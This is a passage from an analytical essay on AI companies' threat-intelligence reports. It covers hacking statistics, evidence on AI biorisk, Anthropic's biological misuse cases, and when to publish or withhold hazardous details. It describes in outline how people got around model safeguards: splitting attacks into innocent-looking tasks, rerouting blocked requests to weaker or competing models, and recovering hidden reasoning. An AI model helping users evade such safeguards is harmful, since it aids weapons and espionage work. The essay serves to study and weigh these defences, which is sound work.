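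| Guru and colleagues | Anthropic bans the account and has enough detail to code it | Accounts | Hackers whose requests look ordinary |
| OpenAI's reports | OpenAI disrupts the activity and chooses to describe it | Networks and operations | Routine misuse by individuals |
| Google's first report | A group Google already tracks uses Gemini | Known state-backed groups | New groups and most criminals |

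These differences can make the companies seem to disagree. Google wrote in February 2026 that state-backed hackers and influence operators had not yet achieved any breakthrough capabilities with AI. Over roughly the same months, Anthropic's share of higher-risk accounts rose steeply. Both could be right, because Google was describing a limited set of state-backed groups, while Anthropic was describing anyone it had banned for hacking. Of those banned accounts, 80% had used Claude Code, a tool that can carry out tasks as well as give advice.

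### Disruption or measurement?

The companies can fairly reply that they publish these reports to stop attacks rather than measure them. OpenAI and Anthropic hope that others will recognise the threats they describe, and Google says it aims to "arm defenders". A representative sample would be of little use for these aims. A detailed account of how a Russian espionage group rebuilds its malware is more useful to a defender in Ukraine than an accurate estimate of how many amateurs ask Claude for a computer virus.

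Guru and colleagues designed their risk score for the same purpose, to identify which attackers and techniques "warrant the most attention from defenders". Whether the 832 accounts are typical matters little for that purpose.

But defenders also need to know what is becoming more common so they can decide where to move people and money. The reply is weaker here, because the companies do make claims about trends. Guru and colleagues wrote that the population of attackers using AI is "not only growing but also drifting towards the riskiest activities". Their main evidence is the rise in the higher-risk share from 33.5% to 56.1%, but a percentage can't show that a population is growing. If Anthropic had caught 400 hackers in the first period, 134 of them higher-risk, and 200 in the second, 112 of them higher-risk, it would have published almost the same percentages even though the number of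 higher-risk hackers it caught had fallen.

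## Have warnings about AI and biological weapons shaped the evidence for them?

AI companies can count the hackers they ban, but none has published a confirmed case of someone using AI to make a biological weapon. The leading companies still guard biology more strictly than almost any other subject because of forecasts and tests. These safeguards now affect what the companies can learn about biological misuse.

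### How biology became a priority

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a burst of news coverage of AI's biological risks, often featuring the heads of think tanks and technology companies, after which governments took up the issue. In 2023, a White House order made biological threats a focus of AI testing. The American and British AI safety institutes began developing their own tests.

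Early experiments gave little support to the concern. In 2023, small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that chatbots would make the most dangerous agents "widely accessible", but they had not checked what the students could have found with an ordinary internet search. Two larger experiments made that comparison, one by the research organisation RAND with 45 participants and one by OpenAI with 100. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from AI. Peppin and colleagues concluded in December 2024 that the available evidence did not support the popular concerns, and called for better ways to study future models.

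The companies made biology a priority anyway. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists biological and chemical capabilities as one of three areas that OpenAI monitors for severe harm. Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards if a model reached a set threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic later called this a precaution prompted by the model's improving test results. The new classifiers covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

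OpenAI did much the same that summer. In June, it predicted in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that its models would soon reach a level it calls "High", at which they could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training. In July, it treated ChatGPT Agent as High, though it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. It repeated this for GPT-5 in almost the same words.

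Readers can easily mistake a precaution for a finding. Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 all launched with strict biological safeguards, which a reader may take as evidence of three dangerous models, although each time the company had said it was unsure whether the model was dangerous. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended OpenAI's approach to other developers. If they follow the advice, they will treat more models as dangerous without any new evidence that they are.

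By 2026, Anthropic was more confident about the danger. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user "significant uplift". At launch, a classifier blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model, Opus 5. In August, Anthropic narrowed the classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests, but professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic also gives verified life scientists access to some other models with looser safeguards.

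A count of diverted questions would therefore be very weak evidence about attackers. If the original classifier diverted 1,000 biology questions a day, the new one would divert about 150 from the same users. The count would rise sharply when Fable 5 launched and fall sharply in August, even if nobody had changed what they asked.

### How much does AI help novices?

The best evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without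 safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). On the easiest core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

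So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had designed it on the assumption that about 19% of people would finish without AI and 40% with it. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from the 6.6% they observed to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Hong and colleagues combined results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This is weak evidence of a modest benefit and fairly good evidence against a very large one, at least for novices using those models.

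Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it became less convinced that it was helping. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. People who have only heard about AI may therefore overrate it. A warning that AI makes biology easy could mislead attackers, much as American warnings about anthrax may have misled al-Qaeda.

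A computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gave a very different result. In it, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The comparison with experts is a little unfair, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time. The study was also small, with ten people working on the written questions and 47 on the coding problems. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting as much out of the models as they could have.

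Both studies used models from around mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so differences between models probably don't explain the gap. AI seems to have helped much more with answering questions than with doing laboratory work. This matters for safeguards because companies often rely on tests that are more like Zhang and colleagues' questions than like laboratory work.

### What about newer models and experts?

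We can't tell from Hong and colleagues' trial how much a 2026 model would help. The newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available during its last 16 days. Participants also struggled with one core task partly because the models kept making mistakes, and newer models may make fewer. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Anthropic's claim about Fable 5 is based on capability assessments, which may overstate how much a novice could do in a laboratory, as similar tests apparently did in 2025. But a large enough improvement in the model could still make a novice dangerous. Repeating Hong and colleagues' trial with current models would help settle this, but their results were published six months after the trial ended, and newer models would be available by the time a repeat was published.

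Experts may get more from AI than novices do, because they can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next, but they can already do much of the work without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an ongoing debate about whether AI mostly makes experts more efficient or enables people with little prior knowledge. It adds that chemical risks have received less testing than biological ones, and that nobody knows whether the tests overstate or understate the danger.

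Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials that a biological attack would require. AI that could train novices would add to the number of potential attackers, while AI that helped only those 30,000 might speed up an existing weapons programme. OpenAI's definition of High focused on novices, and Anthropic's earlier safeguards were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. But the first biological cases Anthropic published all involved working scientists.

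### Anthropic's five cases

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described five cases of people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and wrote that it did "not assert that they intended harm".

| Case | Subject | What the classifiers did | What the user got from Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Making a virus more harmful | Blocked the original requests | Later, help with editing |
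| 2 | How an animal virus adapts to mammals | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models | Mostly clerical help with analysis and planning |
| 3 | How viruses evade the immune system | Allowed the request | A complete grant application in about an hour |
| 4 | Venoms, with the stated aim of finding new drugs | Mostly allowed the work | Help building a database and design tools |
| 5 | Redesigning toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes | Mostly allowed the work | Help with design and progress reports |

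Anthropic found the first case because it prioritizes biological misuse. In May 2026, its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, and reviewers noticed that the research would take place at a military institute. They investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Without the classifier, Anthropic might have missed the platform. But its priority did not create the research, because the scientists had chosen it themselves, unlike some defendants in FBI stings, whose plots began with an informant.

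The priority also affected which cases Anthropic labelled as biological misuse. All five involved research that could be used for good or harm. Anthropic banned the users in the fourth and fifth cases for getting around its regional restrictions, so users' locations may have affected who appeared in the report, as with the weapons engineers.

Anthropic argues that the lack of obvious malice in requests is not very reassuring. It says that someone who openly asks for a weapon is probably unsophisticated, while a capable attacker would make the request look like ordinary science. Scientists working for such an attacker may not know what their work is for. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

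This is a fair point, but it makes the suspicion hard to test, because an openly malicious request would support it and an innocent-looking one hardly counts against it. Suppose that one in 100 research projects like these secretly contributes to a weapons programme, and that those projects look just as innocent as the rest. Anthropic then learns nothing from how innocent a project looks. If secret weapons projects are five times as likely as the others to involve a military institute, an institute's involvement raises the probability that a project is one of them from 1% to about 5%. A 5% chance of helping a weapons programme may well justify a ban, but the project would still very probably have nothing to do with weapons.

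Some descriptions of the report lost this distinction. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, made an almost equally strong claim. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes him describing the cases as "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. In the same article, Anthropic's Jacob Klein said the company did not know whether the work in the first case was meant for a weapon.

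The cases soon entered the political debate. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, told Common Dreams that the country was relying on companies to "voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". If the next threat assessment draws on this coverage instead of Anthropic's own account, it could describe five uncertain cases as attempts to build a weapon.

### The 30-day sweep

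Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it called adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had "notable dual-use potential", meaning the work could also be used to cause harm.

The sweep is more informative than the five cases in one respect, because it started with a kind of institution and also counted the harmless research it found, whereas Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable. It suggests that an average user at one of these institutions is doing normal science. It also supports Anthropic's claim that people connected to such institutions routinely get around its access controls, assuming that most of the institutions are in countries where Claude isn't available.

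The sweep can't show how common dangerous research is. Anthropic did not say how many of the 35 efforts were worrying, and "most" could mean anything from 18 to 34. The sweep would have missed any scientists who had hidden their affiliation well enough. It also covered only state institutions, which excluded terrorists and lone novices, the main reason for the early safeguards.

We also cannot turn the count into a yearly total without knowing how long the projects lasted. If each one used Claude on a single day, 35 projects in 30 days would mean more than 400 a year. If each used Claude regularly for six months, it would mean about 60 a year, because many of the projects would have started before the sweep.

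The sweep would be much more useful if Anthropic ran the same search on universities and military laboratories in the United States and Britain for comparison. If it found a similar share of worrying projects there, the sweep would mostly show that a lot of biology research has both good and bad uses. A much higher share at the adversarial institutions would be better evidence of a threat, although scientists there might also have more reason to use Claude for sensitive work if their own countries' models were worse at it.

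Anthropic took its findings as evidence that states of concern are linked to significant research with possible harmful uses, not as evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". The cases and the sweep support this fairly cautious conclusion, at least if Anthropic has identified the institutions correctly.

### Moving to another model

After Claude refused sensitive requests, the developer of the platform in the first case had it send them to a competitor's model with more permissive safeguards. Anthropic could see the developer building this alternative, which is unusually direct evidence of displacement. Criminologists usually have to infer displacement from a rise in crime elsewhere.

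Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and told governments and the other affected AI companies. The operator still regained access within days. The virus research also continued, and the researchers used Claude to help edit their results.

In the second case, the scientist switched to weaker Claude models instead of a competitor's. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of research on its stronger models, so the scientist did all of the work on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models had provided far less help than a stronger one would have, so the classifiers seem to have reduced the help the scientist received.

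How much blocking a model delays a laboratory depends on which other models the laboratory can use. Suppose Anthropic's best model would save it ten months of work, a competitor's model would save it eight, and an old version of Claude would save it one. Blocking the best model would delay the laboratory by nine months if it had to use the old version, but by only two if it could use the competitor's. Anthropic's safeguards therefore achieve less when competitors are more permissive.

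Displacement also affects the evidence, because requests that go to a competitor disappear from Anthropic's records. Anthropic might conclude that dangerous research has declined, while the competitor will notice an increase only if it is looking for one. The research that stays on Claude will be whatever the classifiers allow, so Anthropic's next cases could involve more toxins and ambiguous grant applications, like the last three, even if scientists were doing just as much of the research that the classifiers block.

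### Does the priority create its own evidence?

In 2024, Peppin and colleagues questioned whether the evidence justified the attention and resources biology was receiving. They also pointed out that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had been involved in three of the four early experiments they reviewed, so the results were less independent than they looked.

In a June 2026 guest post, *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist argued that Anthropic had used the results of its safety tests to justify blocking biologists without publishing enough about the tests for outsiders to check them. The biologist examined a biology benchmark that Anthropic had made available and reported several apparent errors, including a question about a human organ that came with mouse data. These apparent errors are a good reason to want outside checks, but the benchmark measured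 skill at analysing data, not the risk of weapons, and the biologist admitted that the unpublished tests "could be perfectly fine".

It is partly true that the priority given to biology generates its own evidence, as one could argue from these criticisms and Leitenberg's complaint about earlier bioterrorism warnings. Companies warn about biology, build tests and classifiers for it, and then publish what they find. The warnings influenced which experiments people ran and which requests the classifiers caught.

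But the warnings did not determine the results. RAND and OpenAI found no significant benefit from AI in 2024. Hong and colleagues, whose funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, also found no significant benefit. A company seeking only to confirm its fears would have had little reason to support a trial that could easily contradict them.

A better criticism is that reassuring results have had little effect on the safeguards. The companies tightened them in 2025 after the early experiments found no significant benefit, and Anthropic blocked nearly all biology on Fable 5 after Hong and colleagues published their trial. This may have been reasonable, since the models had improved each time. But if reassuring results are always out of date when they appear, and precautions stay in place until somebody proves them unnecessary, the safeguards will tend to get stricter whatever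 the experiments find.

The claim that biology crowds out other harms is harder to assess. Neither Peppin and colleagues nor the anonymous biologist showed it to be true, but there are some signs of it. Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons were running by May 2025, but those for conventional weapons were still new in September 2026, after the group in Yemen had test-fired its rocket. That group was clearly trying to build a weapon, which Anthropic could not say of the scientists in its biological cases.

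On the other hand, Anthropic uses similar classifiers against hacking, so its work on biology may have helped it deal with other kinds of misuse. Volz also writes that biological misuse has received less attention than catastrophic cyberattacks or AI that escapes human control. To settle the question, companies would have to publish how many people and how much money they assign to preventing each kind of harm.

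Others object that companies are the ones making these choices. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies have to make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*. The lack of oversight would be a problem even if the companies had chosen the right priority.

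### The argument from severity

People who defend giving priority to AI-enabled biological weapons don't need many past cases, because they think a single attack could be catastrophic. OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that it was not "acceptable to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before choosing its safeguards. Boaz Barak of OpenAI could not say for sure that ChatGPT Agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but thought releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025).

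Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told Volz that the September cases were real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens. That is a stronger claim than Anthropic made. The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, instead wrote that the cases exposed gaps in the rules on AI, DNA screening and risky research. Her argument holds even if all five scientists had good intentions, because research that makes a virus more dangerous can also cause an accident.

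The basic argument from severity is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people. The chance of no such attack in a century would be 99%, so the lack of past cases would be almost no evidence against the risk. The expected toll would still be 100 deaths a year, and monitoring that prevented a fifth of the risk would save 20 lives a year on average.

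Nobody knows the real probability. If it were one in ten million, the same monitoring would save an average of one life every 50 years. OpenAI acknowledges that its assessments depend on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. Without at least a rough estimate of the probability, this argument can justify almost any precaution if the imagined disaster is large enough.

The harm a precaution causes also matters, and blocking causes much more than monitoring. Scientists can keep working while Anthropic monitors their requests, but if it blocks those requests, they have to use a weaker model or apply for special access. If blocking saved an average of 20 lives a year but delayed treatments that would have saved 50, it would do more harm than good. Anthropic reduced the harm from blocking in August 2026, mainly for patients, students and doctors, but people developing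 new drugs were still waiting for access to Fable 5.

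## What should a threat assessment publish, and what should it withhold?

Anthropic left the names of institutions and countries out of its five biological cases, so readers can't check whether the work was as worrying as the company thought. Publishing everything might have exposed scientists who had done nothing wrong and helped someone else repeat their experiments. Biologists and computer security researchers were arguing about such choices long before AI companies faced them.

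### How true information can do harm

Among information hazards, Bostrom distinguished data hazards from idea hazards. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a skilled person needs. Merely demonstrating that a nuclear bomb works, for example, can make others more likely to succeed in building one. Anthropic's report on the Chinese espionage group GTG-1002 was closer to an idea hazard, because it included no malicious code but showed that AI could do most of the work in a spying campaign.

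A template hazard comes from an example that people can imitate. Hackers could copy the way GTG-1002 divided its attacks among several instances of Claude. Bostrom calls the danger of a vivid description an evocation hazard. The bag of sugar that William Cohen held up on television to represent anthrax probably stuck in viewers' minds better than a written estimate of deaths would have.

Attention hazards are the most awkward information hazards for threat assessments. Bostrom points out that the better defenders identify their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions may be to an enemy, so an accurate list of the ten most dangerous uses of AI would be more hazardous than an inaccurate one. But trying to hide something can draw attention to it. *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried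 to ban it.

Bostrom did not try to judge how common these harms are or how they compare with the benefits of information. The typology can help an author notice a dangerous paragraph, but it doesn't show that the author should delete it.

### Which attackers would learn anything?

The danger of publishing a detail depends on who the likely attackers are. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that if they are few and sophisticated, defenders can share an easily discovered danger widely, because those attackers probably know about it already or soon will. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, most of them may be unable to discover even an easily found danger themselves, so publishing it would help them.

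Lewis and colleagues also suggest asking which part of the knowledge needed for an attack the information supplies. One part is of little use to an attacker who still lacks five others, and the part that is hardest to discover is the most dangerous to publish. In biology, that part may be practical know-how, which scientists seldom write down.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain most if they are skilled enough to use the research but not to have done it themselves, while defenders gain most if an effective defence is possible.

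Suppose 100 hacking groups would each use a certain technique once if they could. Ten already know it, 30 could use it if they had instructions, and 60 couldn't use it even with instructions. Until somebody publishes the technique, defenders can't stop it, so ten attacks succeed. After publication, 40 groups can use it, but defenders know what to look for. If they stop 90% of the attacks, only four succeed. If they stop half, 20 succeed. Publication reduces the number of successful attacks only if defenders can then stop more than 75% of attempts.

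AI could move that threshold either way. If AI models helped half of the unskilled groups follow the instructions, publication would give the technique to 60 new groups instead of 30, and defenders would have to stop more than 86% of attacks. If models instead helped 20 of the Goldilocks groups find the technique on their own, 30 groups would know it before publication, and defenders would have to stop only a quarter of attacks.

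Disclosing a software flaw often favours defenders, because the maker can write a patch and send it to every customer. Biological threats are harder to fix, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that AI researchers can't assume that disclosing their own work will favour defenders. Their analysis leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress, so publishing could be worthwhile even if it helped attackers slightly more than defenders.

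### What secrecy costs

Defenders can't prepare for a threat they don't know about. A hospital needs to know that fraudsters are sending fake invoices before it can train its staff to check for them. An AI company can't contact every hospital individually, so it needs to publish the warning.

A warning can also prevent accidents. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that their modified mousepox virus killed even vaccinated mice. This raised the fear that somebody could alter smallpox in a similar way. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government thought publication was safer largely because another laboratory might otherwise make a much more dangerous virus by accident. Some experts later credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs, while others thought the researchers should never have published it.

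Secrecy can also keep weak claims from being checked. In 2013, scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. For that reason, the journal let them withhold its genetic sequence, but this limited the number of laboratories that could try to develop an antitoxin. Other laboratories later obtained the strain and found that an existing antitoxin worked. The danger was much smaller than it had seemed, and the secrecy had made that harder to discover. Critics of the GTG-1002 report raised a similar concern about claims they couldn't check.

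Determined attackers often already know what a report would tell them, as supporters of openness also argue, but the anthrax hoaxers did not, and governments do not always. Even a ban may be an attention hazard. Lewis and colleagues write that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons were useful and started its own programme.

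### The unilateralist's curse

When several organisations know about the same danger, any one of them can publish it, so the one most optimistic about publishing in effect decides for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this makes publication too likely even if every organisation cares only about the common good.

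Suppose five companies discover the same method of attack, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each company decides independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that release is safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.41

or 41%. The general formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, where *p* is each company's chance of making the mistake and *N* is the number of companies. With 20 companies the chance would be 88%. To bring it down to 10% with five companies, each would have to cut its own chance of a mistake to about 2%.

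These figures assume that the companies make mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same adviser and always made the same mistakes, the chance of release would be only 10%. Real AI companies probably fall in between, since they read much of the same research but employ different people.

Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a possible example. In the late 1970s, people believed only four governments knew how it worked, and all four had kept the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy prevented proper public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether this was a mistake.

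One remedy is for each organisation to be more cautious about publishing when others could publish the same information. In one model, someone deciding alone should act whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. If four people could each act, each should do so only if their estimate exceeds zero by about the size of a typical error. They can follow this rule without talking to one another, but they need a rough idea of how many others have the same information.

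If the five companies in the example voted, and published only when at least three were in favour, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 41% to under 1%. But they would have to tell one another the secret first, and Bostrom and colleagues warn that sharing information can itself be dangerous.

Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem. If the five companies write a joint warning that should be published, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them blocks it.

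### The bird flu papers

The best-known attempt to withhold part of a scientific paper involved H5N1, a bird flu virus. It had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread from person to person. In 2011, two teams reported making versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads among people. Ron Fouchier, who led one team, described its work at a conference in Malta that September. The teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked its biosecurity advisory board to review them.

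Holtcamp (2012) recounts in *One Study, Two Paths* that all 23 board members voted that December to recommend removing key details and giving them only to researchers who needed them. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the board thought the benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk of misuse. The board could not enforce its recommendation, but the journals and researchers agreed to it. In return, *Science* required the government to provide a written plan for sharing the details with responsible scientists who asked for them.

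Nobody managed to set up such a system. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on". In March 2012, the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing one in full and 12 to 6 to recommend the same for the other, according to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The board changed its mind partly because there was no system for sharing the details and partly because it had come to think the research was less dangerous than it first seemed.

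The board became involved after Fouchier's talk had already made the idea public, so removing details from the papers could protect only the data. Months of public argument then revealed which experiments alarmed the experts, a risk that Lewis and colleagues associate with late attempts at secrecy. Publishing the details might help a malicious scientist, but health officials wanted to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses, and withholding that information could have left people less prepared for a natural pandemic.

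An AI company is better placed than the board because it can usually decide what to withhold before outsiders know a case exists. But before withholding details that some defenders need, it should work out how those defenders will get them.

A 2005 dispute concerned a paper that was even more like a threat assessment. Two researchers had modelled a botulinum toxin attack on the American milk supply to show how to protect it. The US health department asked the journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, not to publish the paper. The journal published it anyway, arguing that the public should know about the danger and that open science makes people safer.

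### What Anthropic published and withheld

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic handled biology differently from hacking and fraud, writing that it was also withholding "the specific biological agents or research techniques involved" in the biological cases. But it named chikungunya and avian influenza and said in general terms how the researchers wanted to change them, so it withheld less than it said. This was probably a small hazard, because virologists already know that people do such research and the descriptions don't explain how to do it.

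It said it did this to protect the scientists, since identifying them or their laboratories could expose them to harm. This is a good reason to leave out names. Leaving out the country may help too, if only a few laboratories there study a given virus. But journalists and other scientists then can't check, for instance, whether the institute in the first case was military, and have to trust Anthropic or the people it consulted.

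In the hacking cases, Anthropic published some attackers' aliases, the names of their malware and network addresses they had used. It was more cautious about weaknesses that other attackers could exploit. When a group of Chinese-speaking hackers found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, Anthropic did not name the product.

Anthropic divided the evidence most carefully in a fraud case. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. Anthropic published the apps' names and web domains, which anyone could use to recognise or block them. It privately gave Apple and Google the names under which the studio had published the apps, and details of how the apps hid features from app store reviewers. Apple and Google were the ones who could act on this information. Anthropic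 described the hiding methods publicly only in outline, since other scammers could have copied them.

Anthropic was more open about a technique used against its own model. It explained how two Chinese AI companies had recovered Claude's hidden reasoning to train their own models, and said it was still "introducing new methods" to stop this. Other AI companies can now check whether the technique works on their models, but anyone who wants to copy Claude can read the explanation too. Publishing a shorter description until the fix was ready would probably have been safer.

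### Sharing with a few

On its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic promises to share findings with governments, threat intelligence partners and the public "when relevant". Private sharing can give defenders more detail than is safe to publish. For example, Anthropic told other AI companies how the dating app studio had used their models. Lewis and colleagues favour looking for more options like this between full openness and full secrecy, including checks on who gets access to dangerous information.

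Each extra recipient raises the chance of a leak, following the same formula as the unilateralist's curse. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking a secret in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with ten recipients and 64% with 50. But if the secret has to be kept for only a month, until a patch is ready, the chance with 50 recipients is about 8%. Restricted sharing therefore suits a software flaw better than a method of making a weapon, which may stay dangerous for decades.

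Private sharing also leaves out small charities and anyone else without a sharing agreement, and recipients may be reluctant to criticise a company that gives them useful intelligence. It would help if companies also showed the evidence to independent reviewers who were free to publish even an unfavourable verdict, without the sensitive details. The H5N1 board worked partly like this, since its members could read the full papers and disagree in public.

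### What the law requires

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing severe risks. According to the law firm ZwillGen, when they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and disclose whether outside evaluators took part.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lets developers redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can then at least see that something is missing, and investigators may later be able to check whether the reason was genuine. Trade secrets are the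 most worrying permitted reason, because withholding them protects the company rather than the public.

Serious incidents go through a separate, more private system. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Officials may share the reports with other parts of the state government, the legislature and the federal government. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the state's public records law does not cover the reports, so journalists can't use it to demand copies.

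Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), companies with the most advanced models give regulators detailed reports on those models and publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks. They can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Commission explains that the code's safety chapter concerns only these few companies. Following the code is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, but companies may use others, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026.

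These publication rules mostly concern a company's models and safeguards. They don't require Anthropic or OpenAI to report publicly on the users they ban, so companies still decide whether to write a case report and what to include.

### Who gains from each kind of detail?

A single case report can contain several kinds of information, and an author can make a separate decision about each.

| Content | What attackers gain | What defenders gain | Usually best |
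|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of a threat | An idea, if they hadn't thought of it | A reason to look for it | Publish, without exaggerating how easy it is |
| Method | Instructions, if they have the skill to follow them | Behaviour to watch for | Publish an outline and withhold the hardest step |
| Indicator | A list of what to replace, if it is theirs | A way to find past and current attacks | Publish most and keep some back |
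| Impact | Evidence that the method works, or publicity | A basis for setting priorities | Publish, including failures |
| Defence gap | A target | Something to fix, if they are able to | Tell those who can fix it first |

Publishing that a threat exists is usually safe when attackers already use the method widely. Publishing a forecast of something nobody has tried is riskier, especially if many people could do it cheaply.

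Defenders often need less detail about a method than an attacker would need to repeat it. If other AI companies know that hackers split an attack into innocent-looking tasks, they can examine a user's requests together. They don't need the exact wording that got Claude to help. A few specialists might want it for testing, and Anthropic could send it to them privately.

Unlike most details in a threat assessment, indicators such as web domains mainly help the group they describe, and only until it replaces its equipment. Other attackers learn little from them. Indicators are therefore among the safest details to publish, provided the company has warned known victims and withheld enough to keep watching the group, as Mandiant did with APT1.

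Publishing figures on an attack's impact can attract imitators if the attack succeeded, and an influence operation may use such figures to impress its funders. But without these figures, defenders can't tell a serious threat from a failed experiment. Also publishing failures gives defenders a more accurate picture, and may deter some attackers who would otherwise have read only about successes.

Gaps in defences need the most care. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises researchers to take as few steps as possible towards a real hazard. Someone who finds a weakness in the software that screens DNA orders, for example, should not prove it by making something dangerous. They can tell the software's maker privately and publish once it has a fix. If the maker does nothing, a publication deadline may push it to act and let customers protect themselves. A deadline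 makes much less sense when no fix is possible, as with a virus that has no vaccine, because publishing the details after 90 days would help attackers as much as publishing them immediately.

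## How can a correct priority be told from a self-confirming one?

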